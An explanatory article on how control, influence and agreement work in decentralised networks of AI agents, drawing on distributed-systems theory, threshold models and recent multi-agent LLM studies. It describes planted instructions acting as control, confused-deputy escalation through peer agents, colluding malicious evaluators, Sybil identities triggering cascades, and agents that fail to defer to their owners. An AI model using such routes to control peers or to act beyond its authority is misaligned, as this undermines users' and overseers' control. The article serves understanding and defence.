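# Coordination and control among many AI agents in a decentralised network

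## What it means for one AI agent to control another

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out its own actions towards a goal. Most agents in use today combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with ordinary software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before planning the next step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's wider textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including chess engines and self-driving cars.

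An AI system can be an agent and still be closely supervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, or how independently of its user an agent acts, from capability, and classes most agents as less than fully autonomous. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files unaided, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

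Agents form a network once they can affect one another, whether through messages or just through a file that both can open. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few connected their agents on purpose, but that agents working for different members of staff could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Suppose that ten agents can all read the same folder on a server. They have to write one report together and must choose between two outlines, A and B. Agent 4 favours A.

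### Copies, strangers and the missing centre

All ten agents might run the same model. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results available to the model at that moment. According to *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's manual for running its coding agent in groups, a new team member receives the project's files and a starting instruction, but not the earlier conversation of the agent that launched it. Two copies can therefore have different information and work towards different goals. They can also have different permissions (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). So ten copies count as ten agents, though they share the model's habits, including its flaws.

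Agents from different developers know much less about each other. They usually connect through the Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for handing work from one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the agent that hands over the work gets no access to the other's tools, memory, model or plan. It sees a task number, the task's status as it changes, and a card on which the other agent describes itself. Agent 4 could guess fairly well how a copy of itself would respond to an argument for outline A, but it has little information for predicting how another developer's agent would respond.

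A network is decentralised when its agents can reach one another and no single agent holds authority over all of them. Reid and colleagues classify networks by the humans behind them: one organisation may govern every agent, several may accept common rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A network governed by one organisation can still be decentralised under the first definition. For example, a company can own ten agents and give none of them authority over the rest, even though an engineer at the company could switch them all off.

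### Control, influence and agreement

Control here means the ability to determine what another agent does, even when that agent would choose otherwise. Influence means changing what another agent chooses, through information, argument, requests or example, while it remains free to refuse. Agent 4 influences Agent 7 if it convinces Agent 7 that outline A is better, and has some control over Agent 7 if it can lock Agent 7 out of the store.

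*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects several other definitions. A military definition describes control as a commander's authority over subordinates, and a management one describes it as the process by which managers make sure their staff carry out a strategy. Both presuppose a superior, which a decentralised network lacks. The paper itself defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, Agent 4 is in control if it reliably gets outline A, even if it does so by persuading the others.

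The narrower sense is more useful for a group of peers because it depends on what happens when an agent refuses. An agent that always persuades nine others looks like a commander until one of the nine refuses because its user has given it new instructions. Attackers can blur the distinction between persuasion and control by planting instructions in a document or a tool's output, which some agents follow as if their user had given them. Such an agent is only nominally free to refuse, and it seems right to count the planted text as a means of control for as long as it works.

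Agents can agree without any of them controlling or influencing the others. Ten copies of one model that read the same files may all pick outline A without communicating. Different models often give the same answer too, even when it is wrong. In a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A unanimous vote for A is therefore poor evidence that Agent 4 persuaded anyone. To show influence, an observer needs some idea of what the others would have chosen without Agent 4's message. The vote also doesn't prove that all ten prefer A, since agents may go along with what looks like the majority.

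### The means of control

Permissions are the most common means of control. Zhou and Zhang define a permission as approval for one specific operation, such as writing to a folder, and an agent's authority as all the resources it may access and effects it may produce. A user delegates some authority to an agent under stated conditions, and the agent proves what it holds with a credential, typically a digital token. Whoever issues credentials can withhold them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that permissions should last only as long as the task and expire automatically when an agent stops meeting the conditions of trust, and that there should be limits on which permissions an agent may pass on.

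This kind of control mostly works by preventing actions. Without write permission, Agent 7 cannot save outline B, but no permission setting will make it write a good draft of A. Withdrawal can also be incomplete. Zhou and Zhang note that a saved copy can remain after an agent loses access to the original, and that a helper agent can carry on after the agent that sent it has changed its plan.

Well-designed software doesn't let a persuasive message count as permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, marks messages from other agents as not coming from the user, and no agent can give consent on the user's behalf. In less careful systems, an agent with wide permissions may carry out a request from an agent that has none, a failure that security engineers call the confused deputy. Reid and colleagues observe that agents tend to assume that somebody has authorised the requests they receive.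 An agent that lacks a permission can therefore get the same result by influencing a peer that has it.

A second way to control other agents is to own a resource they share, because the owner sets the terms on which they use it. That resource may be the channel they use to communicate. In a Claude Code team, for example, each agent's mailbox is a file, and a message goes out only if the software can write to that file. Anyone who could make the mailbox folder unwritable could stop the agents from messaging each other.

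An agent can also control another by stopping its process, the running program. On Linux, the operating system of most servers, a process may send a stop signal to another only if it has special privileges or runs under the same user account, according to the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*. If the ten agents run under separate accounts, none can stop another this way without special privileges. If an engineer has put all ten under one account for convenience, any agent with command-line access can stop any other, even if the engineer didn't mean to allow it.

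An agent without the power to compel another can only make requests. The lead agent of a Claude Code team may ask a team member to shut down, and the member may reject the request with an explanation. The human user, however, can stop that member by pressing one key. Agents from different developers can also refuse requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the Agent2Agent protocol, includes a "rejected" state for a task that an agent has decided not to perform. An agent can ask another to cancel work in progress, but under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* the cancellation may fail, for instance because the work has already finished.

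Reward and punishment are harder to transfer from human life. An employer can dismiss people, but agents' identities are transient, and Reid and colleagues conclude that dismissal and legal liability do not deter them. The reward that shapes a language model comes in training, when its developer adjusts the model to make some behaviour more likely, and other agents have no access to that process. A peer may have smaller things to offer or withhold, such as its own work, a payment or a good score in a reputation system. These matter only to an agent whose task depends on them, and that agent can still refuse to comply and go without them.

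An ordinary peer usually does not own the store and cannot issue or revoke another agent's credentials, stop a process under another account or retrain another agent. It can send messages, set an example, withhold its own work and obstruct other agents. An agent that launches others has more control. The lead in a Claude Code team can choose a new member's model and, by picking a ready-made role for it, its tools, but the lead still has to ask that member to shut down.

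### Who can write to the file store

If Agent 4 has the only write permission, the outline in the store will be A. The other nine agents can object, but they cannot change the file. Agent 4 controls the file but not the other agents, which may send poor drafts, send none, or email a rival report to the user if they have email. It gains some leverage over them if their tasks require them to get work into the store, because it can reward agents that follow outline A by accepting their drafts and punish the others by rejecting theirs. Agent 4 keeps this control and leverage until whoever issued the permission revokes it.

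When all ten agents have write permission, any agent can save outline A and any other can replace it with B a second later. Anthropic warns that two team members who edit the same file overwrite each other's work. Every agent can obstruct the others, but none can settle which outline stays. Even nine agents that favour A cannot keep it in place if the tenth goes on rewriting the file. They could agree that each agent will edit only its own files, as Anthropic advises, but that depends on all ten keeping to the agreement. A lock is more reliable because the software enforces it. When Claude Code agents claim tasks from a shared list, the software locks the file, giving one agent exclusive use for that moment so that two of them cannot claim the same task at once.

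A human administrator may instead keep the write permission and let the agents only read and propose. No agent then controls the outline, and all ten compete to influence the administrator. The network is still decentralised among the agents, but it now has a central decision-maker outside it, who can settle a five–five split so that it need not delay the report. How much this helps depends on whether the administrator really decides. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than human reviewers can follow. Approval can also become a formality. In Claude Code, a team member that has to plan before it acts sends its plan to the lead, but the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. The member's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

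### Public and private action

An action is public when the other agents can see it and private when they cannot. If Agent 4 saves its vote for outline A in the shared store, the vote is public. Its reasoning beforehand is private, and so is a vote it sends only to the administrator. The difference matters because the other nine agents can act only on the choices they can see.

An action can be hidden from other agents and still be visible to human overseers. The user of a Claude Code team can read any member's transcript, so a message from Agent 4 to Agent 7 is hidden from the other eight agents but not from the user. An agent that votes in private is therefore not necessarily evading oversight. Conversely, ten agents may write to a folder so fast, or in such a shorthand of their own, that no human can follow, yet their actions are still public in the sense used here. If the agents belong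 to different organisations, each organisation may be able to see only its own agents' logs.

### What theory, experiment and observation can show

Theorists start from assumptions about how many agents there are, whether messages can go missing, and whether some agents may lie. They then prove what any group that fits those assumptions can or cannot guarantee. Under some assumptions, no group can guarantee agreement. These results apply to language models as much as to any other program, provided the assumptions fit, but a proof can't establish how often real agents will run into the cases where a guarantee fails.

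An experimenter can run the ten agents many times with open votes and many times with hidden ones, change nothing else, and attribute any consistent difference to visibility. This is the best way to separate influence from agreement, because the runs without messages show what the agents choose when left alone. But the setup is artificial, and Reid and colleagues caution that a test predicts behaviour in real use less well when it simplifies the surroundings or replaces the other parties with simulated ones.

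Observers can study agents as they are, with real tools and in numbers that few laboratories would pay for, and can find behaviour that nobody thought to test. But they see only one run of events, so they can't compare it with one in which Agent 4 kept quiet, and the record may include little beyond the agents' public actions. Even counting the participants can be difficult. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners, according to Reid and colleagues. A large majority of accounts on such a site might therefore express the wishes of relatively few people.

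## Why no single agent can command the rest

Suppose Agent 4 stops arguing for outline A and orders the others to use it. Even if the other nine are willing to take orders, they all have to receive the same order, know who sent it, and know how long to wait for it. If some are unwilling, somebody has to make them comply. Computer scientists worked on the problems of agreement long before language models existed, because the machines behind a shared database or a missile defence system also have to act on the same information. Their proofs show what can be guaranteed under particular assumptions.

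### Three generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commanding general who sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Loyal lieutenants want to obey, but any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. A procedure for passing on the order works if all loyal lieutenants carry out the same order, and if that order is the one the commander sent whenever the commander is loyal.

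A traitor may do anything, including telling different generals different things. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine. In networks of language models, the term also covers honest mistakes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as Byzantine if it follows the procedure but gets the answer wrong, because the other agents can't tell it from a liar.

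Communication between the generals is assumed to be reliable. Every message arrives intact, the recipient knows who sent it, and a general can tell when an expected message has not come. But the messages are oral, so the sender controls their contents and can misreport what someone else said.

Suppose there are three agents, with Agent 1 as commander. Agent 2 receives the order "A" from Agent 1, and then Agent 3 reports that its own order was "B". Either Agent 1 is honest and sent A to both, and Agent 3 is lying, or Agent 1 sent A to one and B to the other, and Agent 3 is telling the truth. Agent 2 sees the same messages in both cases. If Agent 1 is honest, Agent 2 has to choose A, so it must choose A whenever it sees these messages. By the same reasoning, Agent 3 must choose B whenever Agent 1 orders B and Agent 2 reports A. So if Agent 1 is the traitor and sends A to Agent 2 and B to Agent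 3, the two honest agents each follow the order they received and write different outlines. Further discussion doesn't help, because a traitor that lies consistently can keep the two cases looking alike.

For larger groups, the number of agents n and the number of traitors f must satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1, so ten agents can cope with three traitors but not with four. To see why nine agents cannot cope with three, suppose that nine generals had a procedure that could. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of three of the nine. One traitor among the three would account for only three traitors among the nine, so the procedure would protect three generals against one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also proved that the same bound applies if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

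With four agents and one traitor, a simple procedure works. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If the commander is honest and one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant has two true copies and one false. If the commander sent three different orders, all three lieutenants hold the same three values, find no majority and fall back on the same default. The number of messages grows quickly, though. For ten agents and up to three traitors, the general version takes four rounds and more than 3,000 messages to pass on one order, unless the agents combine some of them.

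The result changes if nobody can fake or alter an honest agent's signed message and anyone can check a signature. Agent 3 can then no longer claim that Agent 1 ordered B unless Agent 1 signed that order. If Agent 1 signed both orders, the honest lieutenants exchange the signed copies, see that the commander lied, and apply the same rule to the same pair of orders. Lamport and colleagues gave a procedure of this kind that works for any number of traitors. It makes the honest agents act alike, though they may still act badly. If six of ten agents are traitors, for example, the traitors still win a majority vote even when every honest agent counts it correctly.

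The bound also matters less when agents can check the content of a message for themselves. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of language-model agents kept their consensus on school maths problems with up to six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an honest agent can solve a maths problem itself and ignore the liars, whereas it has no way to work out which outline Agent 1 ordered. Staying within the bound also doesn't guarantee agreement among agents that only talk things over. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted language-model agents can fail to agree even well within it.

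### Waiting for an agent that may have crashed

The generals could tell when a message was missing. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) drops that assumption. Its agents never lie, and the network delivers every message exactly once. But a message may take any length of time, the agents have no synchronised clocks, and they can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Under these conditions, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if even one agent may crash. In a deterministic procedure, an agent's state and the message it receives fully determine its next step. The guarantee that the group will eventually decide is called liveness.

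Suppose the ten agents vote on the outline and have agreed that a tie means B. Nine votes are in, five for A and four for B, and Agent 7 is silent. If it has crashed, the others could wait forever. If they close the vote, A wins. But Agent 7 may have voted for B, and its vote may so far have reached only Agent 2, which would then count a tie and choose B. The agents could hold another round to find out who has heard from Agent 7, but they would have to wait for the replies, and one of those may be late too.

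The proof shows that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if even one agent might crash. Both outcomes must be possible, so if every starting position had a fixed outcome, some would lead to A and others to B. Changing one agent's preference at a time can turn a position that leads to A into one that leads to B, so somewhere along the way the outcome would switch between two positions that differ only in, say, Agent 7's preference. But if Agent 7 crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell those two positions apart and must decide the same way in both. So at least one starting position leaves the outcome open. Fischer and colleagues then showed that from any open situation, the network can deliver messages in an order that includes the oldest one and still leaves the outcome open. Repeating this forever produces a run in which every message arrives, no agent crashes,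 and the group never decides.

Such a run may be very unlikely, but a procedure can't exclude it under the theorem's assumptions. Designers can avoid the problem by changing those assumptions. They can set a time limit and treat late messages as absent, at the risk of ignoring agents that are only slow. They can also let the agents make random choices, so that the group decides with probability 1. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but that isn't enough, because the procedure has to use the randomness in the right way. Without time limits, it is also hard for one agent to command another. If Agent 4 gives an order and hears nothing back, it can't tell whether the other agent has crashed, is still working or has decided to ignore it.

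### One participant with many identities

A bound on the number of traitors is useful only if the agents can count one another. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) considered open networks in which an agent knows a distant participant only by the identity it presents, such as a cryptographic key. One participant can create many keys and pose as many participants, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

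Suppose that nine honest agents share a network with one hostile participant. If the hostile participant creates four identities, it controls four of the thirteen apparent members, the most that the 3f + 1 bound allows. A fifth identity breaks the bound, and with ten it can outvote the honest agents. Signatures don't prevent this, because each false identity can sign messages with its own key, and a signature doesn't show that two keys belong to different participants.

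A network can limit how many false identities a participant creates by requiring each newcomer to, for example, store a large amount of data or solve a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that such tests cannot eliminate false identities, because a participant with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as 50 members. The tests must also take place at the same time, or an attacker can pass one and then reuse the same computer to take the next under a new name.

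If members instead vouch for newcomers, attackers numerous enough to supply the required vouchers can admit as many false identities as they like. Even a single weak attacker can gain multiple identities if members test newcomers at different times. If a network has 90 honest members and requires three vouchers, the attacker can pass the tests of 30 separate groups of three, one after another, and obtain 30 identities. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under the unrealistic assumptions that participants have nearly equal resources and that all of them test all newcomers at once.

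AI agents make counting votes even harder, because one operator can openly run many of them, as on Moltbook. If that operator writes all their instructions, it seems wrong to treat their votes as independent opinions.

### A lone punisher pays for nothing

Agent 4 might try to rule by punishment instead. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule, perhaps by using shared computing time for its own task. Any other agent can punish it by withholding work, which takes 3 from the rule-breaker and 1 from the punisher. If Agent 4 punishes alone, it loses 1 and the rule-breaker is still 7 ahead. The rule-breaker is still 1 ahead if three agents punish it, and ends up 2 behind only if a fourth joins them.

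Whether four agents will act depends on what each expects of the others. Suppose deterring the next violation is worth 2 to each agent. An agent that expects exactly three others to punish should join them, because it gives up 1 to gain 2. If it expects fewer than three, its contribution is wasted, and if it expects four or more, the others will deter the violation without it. The outcome is therefore stable only when nobody punishes or exactly four agents do.

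Nine potential punishers can form 126 different groups of four, and they have to agree on which group will act. They also have to agree that somebody broke the rule, which a Byzantine agent may deny or falsely allege. So before they can enforce anything, they have to solve an agreement problem, with the same difficulties over lies, silence and false identities.

If Agent 4 can remove only 3 from an agent that gains 10 by disobeying, it can enforce its orders only while three other agents back them, and any of those three can withdraw support. This example assumes that all agents have equal power to punish, since an agent that could remove 11 by itself would need no allies.

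### Decisions with and without a leader

Designers of networks that may contain malicious language-model agents have often appointed a leader, which proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, object that a malicious leader can waste a whole round, forcing the group to start again under a new one. Mediocre proposals can also win. If seven agents each vote for the leader's answer when it is at least as good as their own, the fourth-best answer can win with four votes, although three better answers are available.

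An alternative called DecentLLMs has no leader. Worker agents answer the user's question in parallel without consulting each other. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic, and send their scores to one another. Each evaluator then combines the scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a few extreme scores can't move very far. It selects the answer with the highest combined score. Since the honest evaluators all work from the same scores, they all send the user the same answer.

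On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park estimate 64 for a system whose leader needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one whose leader needs a simple majority. They assumed, without running these systems, that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still win the vote. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best or fifth-best answer. The gaps of 7 and 21 points therefore show how much an unlucky choice of leader could lower the score, but are little guide to how an average leader would do.

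The speed comparison has the same limitation, because Jo and Park assumed the worst case, in which malicious agents take the lead one after another. Under that assumption, the delay in the leader-based systems rose almost in proportion to the number of malicious agents, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus however many there were.

They also tested resistance to collusion on a single question, using eight honest evaluators and a growing number of malicious ones. The malicious evaluators gave a malicious worker full marks and everyone else zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators. With seven, it chose the malicious worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest evaluators were also not very reliable judges. With only one malicious evaluator, a wrong answer ranked above two correct ones.

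DecentLLMs can tolerate nearly half of its evaluators being malicious, rather than just under a third, because it makes more favourable assumptions: agents have signing keys, messages arrive within a known time, and most workers and most evaluators are honest. These assumptions deal with forged messages and endless waiting, but the system also assumes that the agents can count one another. Lee and colleagues add that the geometric median is brittle when scores vary widely, and that every evaluator needs a connection to every worker. Jo and Park acknowledge the problem with varying scores, but say it didn't arise in their example because the malicious answers were so obviously bad.

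In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards some of the lowest-scoring ones, and revises its own answer based on the rest. They compared this with an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. They tested both methods on 100 maths problems, using groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary that always claimed full confidence. The majority answer of the honest agents was right on 78–79% of the problems under the new method and 38–49% under the old one, depending on how the agents were connected.

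A leaderless group can choose the best answer more easily than it can divide up work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave sets of twenty programming tasks to teams of up to five agents, some with fixed assignments and others left to divide the tasks among themselves. The median team with fixed assignments worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-organising team worked 0.88 times as fast. Self-organising teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with fixed assignments, because their members overwrote each other's files or started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. However, they coped better with slow members, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished tasks. No agent gave orders in the teams with fixed assignments, since the researchers had allocated the tasks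 in advance. The advantage came from having a plan, which a group of peers could also have if they could agree on one.

### How control can still arise

These obstacles don't make control impossible, because agreeing on a decision is different from obeying an agent. Ten agents can agree on outline B over Agent 4's objections, and Agent 4 can control Agent 7 through its permissions while the ten agree on nothing. A proof that a group can't guarantee consensus therefore doesn't rule out one agent dominating another.

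Agents may also follow orders that nobody can enforce. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of agents write reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could order revisions and one from a team whose manager could only comment. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring an order, but of the 34 times a writer submitted another draft, it returned the old one unchanged only once.

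The writers complied only superficially. The median revision kept 88% of the previous draft, and the writers mostly softened their claims and added qualifications. Reports from the teams with a commanding manager contained 53% more hedging words, and a panel of language models judged them less useful, though two human readers disagreed with each other about which reports were better. The manager strongly influenced the writers but did not control them, because they could have refused.

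Leaders can help a group even when they can't enforce their decisions. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents harvested a shared resource. In some groups, an elected leader set the policy, but each agent decided privately how much to take. The groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than those with no leader, and kept the resource going more than twice as long.

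An agent can gain control in the strict sense from a bottleneck, a resource that the others need and can't get elsewhere. Suppose that all ten agents pay for their use of a language model from one account, which Agent 4 administers. Agent 4 can stop any of the others from working, and a disobedient agent could easily lose more that way than the 10 it would gain by breaking a rule. Agent 4 can then punish the others without help from allies, at least until they find another source of funds. Computing power can have a similar effect in a network that tests newcomers with puzzles, because the participant with the most computing power can use it to gain extra identities and votes.

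A central position in the network also gives an agent power. The bound of 3f + 1 applies when every agent can message every other directly. If the nine others can communicate only through Agent 4, it can divide them by itself if it turns traitor, although the bound would allow three traitors among ten. Agent 4 can rewrite the messages it relays, and although signatures would reveal the changes, it could still withhold messages. Lamport and colleagues showed that even signed messages can't guarantee agreement unless the loyal generals form a connected network among themselves.

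Adding links that bypass the hub remedies this. To withstand up to F Byzantine neighbours per agent, Lee and colleagues recommend a network in which, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group includes an agent with F + 1 or more links to agents outside that group. A network with a single hub fails this test even for F = 1, since each outer agent has only one link. The extra links cost money because agents must process more messages.

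Finally, an authority may decide who counts as a member. Douceur pointed out that networks often depend on a central authority even when they don't obviously have one. One file-storage system identified its computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of those addresses. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the most commonly cited defence, but in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person that each participant gets only one identity, which is expensive and can slow down a large network. The certifier also has to revoke lost and stolen identities. If it revokes Agent 7's identity, Agent 7 can keep running and sending messages, but the other agents will no longer count its vote.

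## How a majority forms when agents can act publicly or privately

A group without a commander often adopts whatever option most of its members choose. The number of agents who prefer outline B isn't enough to predict whether B will win, because an agent's choice can depend on how many others it has already seen choose B. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) worked out the consequences for riots, strikes and other choices between two options.

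### A gap in the chain

A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. In a riot, it depends on how much the person gains by rioting and on the risk of arrest, which falls as the crowd grows. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone.

Suppose 100 agents are using outline A and may switch to B, and their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one agent at each value. The agent with threshold 0 switches, and the agent with threshold 1 sees this and follows. Two agents have now switched, which is enough for the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have switched. A chain in which each visible action leads more agents to act is called a cascade. If the agent with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first agent would still switch, but every other agent would need to see at least two switches, so the cascade would stop after one.

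The change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but an observer would probably conclude that the two groups wanted different things. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals for the first riot and a lone troublemaker for the second.

Let r be the share of the group that has acted so far, and F(r) the share whose thresholds are at or below r. After the next step, the share that has acted is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. For example, if 30% have acted and 45% have thresholds of 30% or less, 45% will have acted after the next step.

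Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When he widened the spread without changing the average, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A wider spread includes more people with very low thresholds, eventually enough to trigger nearly everyone else.

Real groups may be less fragile than this. Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, argues that the simple model exaggerates the problem because its members never communicate in both directions. In the group where the cascade stopped at one, two agents have a threshold of 2. If they could talk to each other, they could switch together, and each would then see two others using B. With three agents now using B, the agent with threshold 3 would switch too, and the cascade would run to 100. Macy and Evtushenko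 (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can also make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. The randomness in a language model's output might fill a gap in the thresholds by occasionally making an agent act one step early.

### Hidden actions and false ones

In the earlier example of 100 agents with thresholds from 0 to 99, if the agent with threshold 1 switches to B but tells only the administrator, the agent with threshold 2 sees one switch instead of two and stays with A. The cascade stops with two agents using B, only one of them visibly. A switch hidden later in the cascade stops fewer agents from switching. If only the agent with threshold 50 hides its switch, 51 agents end up using B.

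A fake public action can have the opposite effect. In the group where nobody has a threshold of 1, if an attacker adds one false identity that appears to switch, the other agents see two switches, so both agents with threshold 2 follow. That makes four visible switches, and the cascade continues until all 100 real agents use B. A Sybil attacker with too few identities to outvote the honest agents may therefore still succeed with just one, if it acts at the right moment.

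All of this assumes that every agent sees every public action. Granovetter relaxed the assumption by letting people give more weight to what their friends do. Someone with a threshold of 50% stays out of a riot that 48 of 100 people have joined. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the rioters, and friends count double, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. An agent may see far less than this. If its software shows it only the five latest votes, three switches in a row will look like a majority.

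### When every agent has the same threshold

Copies of one model with the same instructions may all have nearly the same threshold. If it is 0, they all act at once. If it is 5, none of them acts first, but once any five of 100 agents have acted for other reasons, the remaining 95 follow together. So either all the agents act or almost none do.

Suppose that each of 100 copies has one opportunity to act unprompted and a 2% probability of taking it, and that if at least five do, all the rest follow. The chance of such a cascade is about 5%. If the probability for each copy rises to 5%, perhaps because someone reworded the instructions, the chance of a cascade rises to about 56%. Testing might not reveal the risk beforehand, because at 2%, ten trial runs of the whole group would more likely than not include no cascade.

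If the copies acted privately, the others would never find out, so there would be no cascades. On average, two of the 100 would act in the first case and five in the second. However, copies can receive different information, which may spread out their thresholds and make partial cascades possible.

### Public support and private opposition

A threshold doesn't explain why somebody waits. The economist Kuran (1989) offered an explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires*, to show why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone. He distinguished a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. Misrepresenting the private preference is called preference falsification.

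In Kuran's model, people choose a public position by weighing reputation against integrity. Other people reward or punish them for the side they take, and the reward grows with the number of people on that side. They lose integrity by expressing a view they don't hold. They ignore the effect of their choice on who governs, because one person's support hardly matters. Strong opponents of the government therefore have low thresholds for publicly opposing it, since they would lose more integrity by pretending to support it.

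Kuran gave an example in which public opposition is stable at both 0% and 100%. If people expect less than 20% to side with the opposition, support for it falls to zero. If they expect more than 20%, it grows to 100%. In another example, a fifth of the population has the strongest possible private preference for the opposition, yet none of them says so, because nobody else does. Unanimous support for outline A could similarly hide a lot of private support for B, and a small event that changed the agents' expectations could reverse the vote.

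Iran fits this account fairly well. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study called Iran an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran also cites later accounts by Iranians who had joined the Shah's party but privately resented having to. Those accounts are weaker evidence because, as he notes, people have good reason after a revolution to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. They may also have changed their minds only during the revolution. Answers collected in private before the change would be more convincing, and experimenters can collect such answers from AI agents.

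The new majority may be no more sincere than the old one. Once the opposition has won, people who preferred the old government have a reason to hide that preference. Likewise, if nine out of ten agents publicly use B after a cascade, some of those nine may still prefer A.

### When members misjudge each other

Preference falsification can occur even when no one is mistaken about what the others prefer. Ten agents could all prefer B and know that the others do too, yet keep voting for A because each expects a penalty for going first. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately reject a norm but follow it publicly because each mistakenly believes that the others accept it.

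The best-known example is drinking at American universities. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller in which students said they were less comfortable with campus drinking than their friends or the average student were. They could see each other's drinking but not each other's misgivings. In an earlier study by Perkins and Berkowitz, fewer than 20% of students personally held one of the two most permissive attitudes to drinking, but over 60% thought one of these was the general attitude on campus.

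A mistaken belief about what most people think can become partly true when people shift their own views towards it. Prentice and Miller found evidence of this among male students, whose private attitudes moved over time towards what they wrongly believed the average student thought.

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether exposing the mistake would change behaviour. They assigned new students at Princeton to one of two kinds of group discussion. In one, students learned that their peers were less comfortable with drinking than they appeared. In the other, they talked about making responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the first group reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week and the second 5.05. The difference is large but only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and it rests on self-reports from 143 of the original 452 students.

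Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the discussion made the norm less binding, because students learned that support for it wasn't universal. Better estimates of the average student's comfort don't seem to explain the discussion's effect, since both groups' estimates had improved by the follow-up, and the first group's had not improved more than the second's.

### Knowing what the others know

Correcting each member's beliefs separately may not be enough to get them to act together. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) describes coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others do too. To be confident that others will act, a person needs to know what the others know, including what they know about everyone else. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

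Chwe compares copying people into an email openly with copying them in blind. Suppose the administrator finds out that all ten agents prefer B, and tells each of them by blind copy. Agent 4 then knows that Agent 7 prefers B, but not whether Agent 7 received the news, so it can't tell whether Agent 7 will risk switching. If the administrator copies everyone in openly, each agent can see that the others received the same message. A notice in the shared store also works if all the agents read the store and know that the others do. Private replies work less well, because if Agent 7 confirms to Agent 4 that it got the message, Agent 7 still doesn't know whether Agent 4 received the confirmation.

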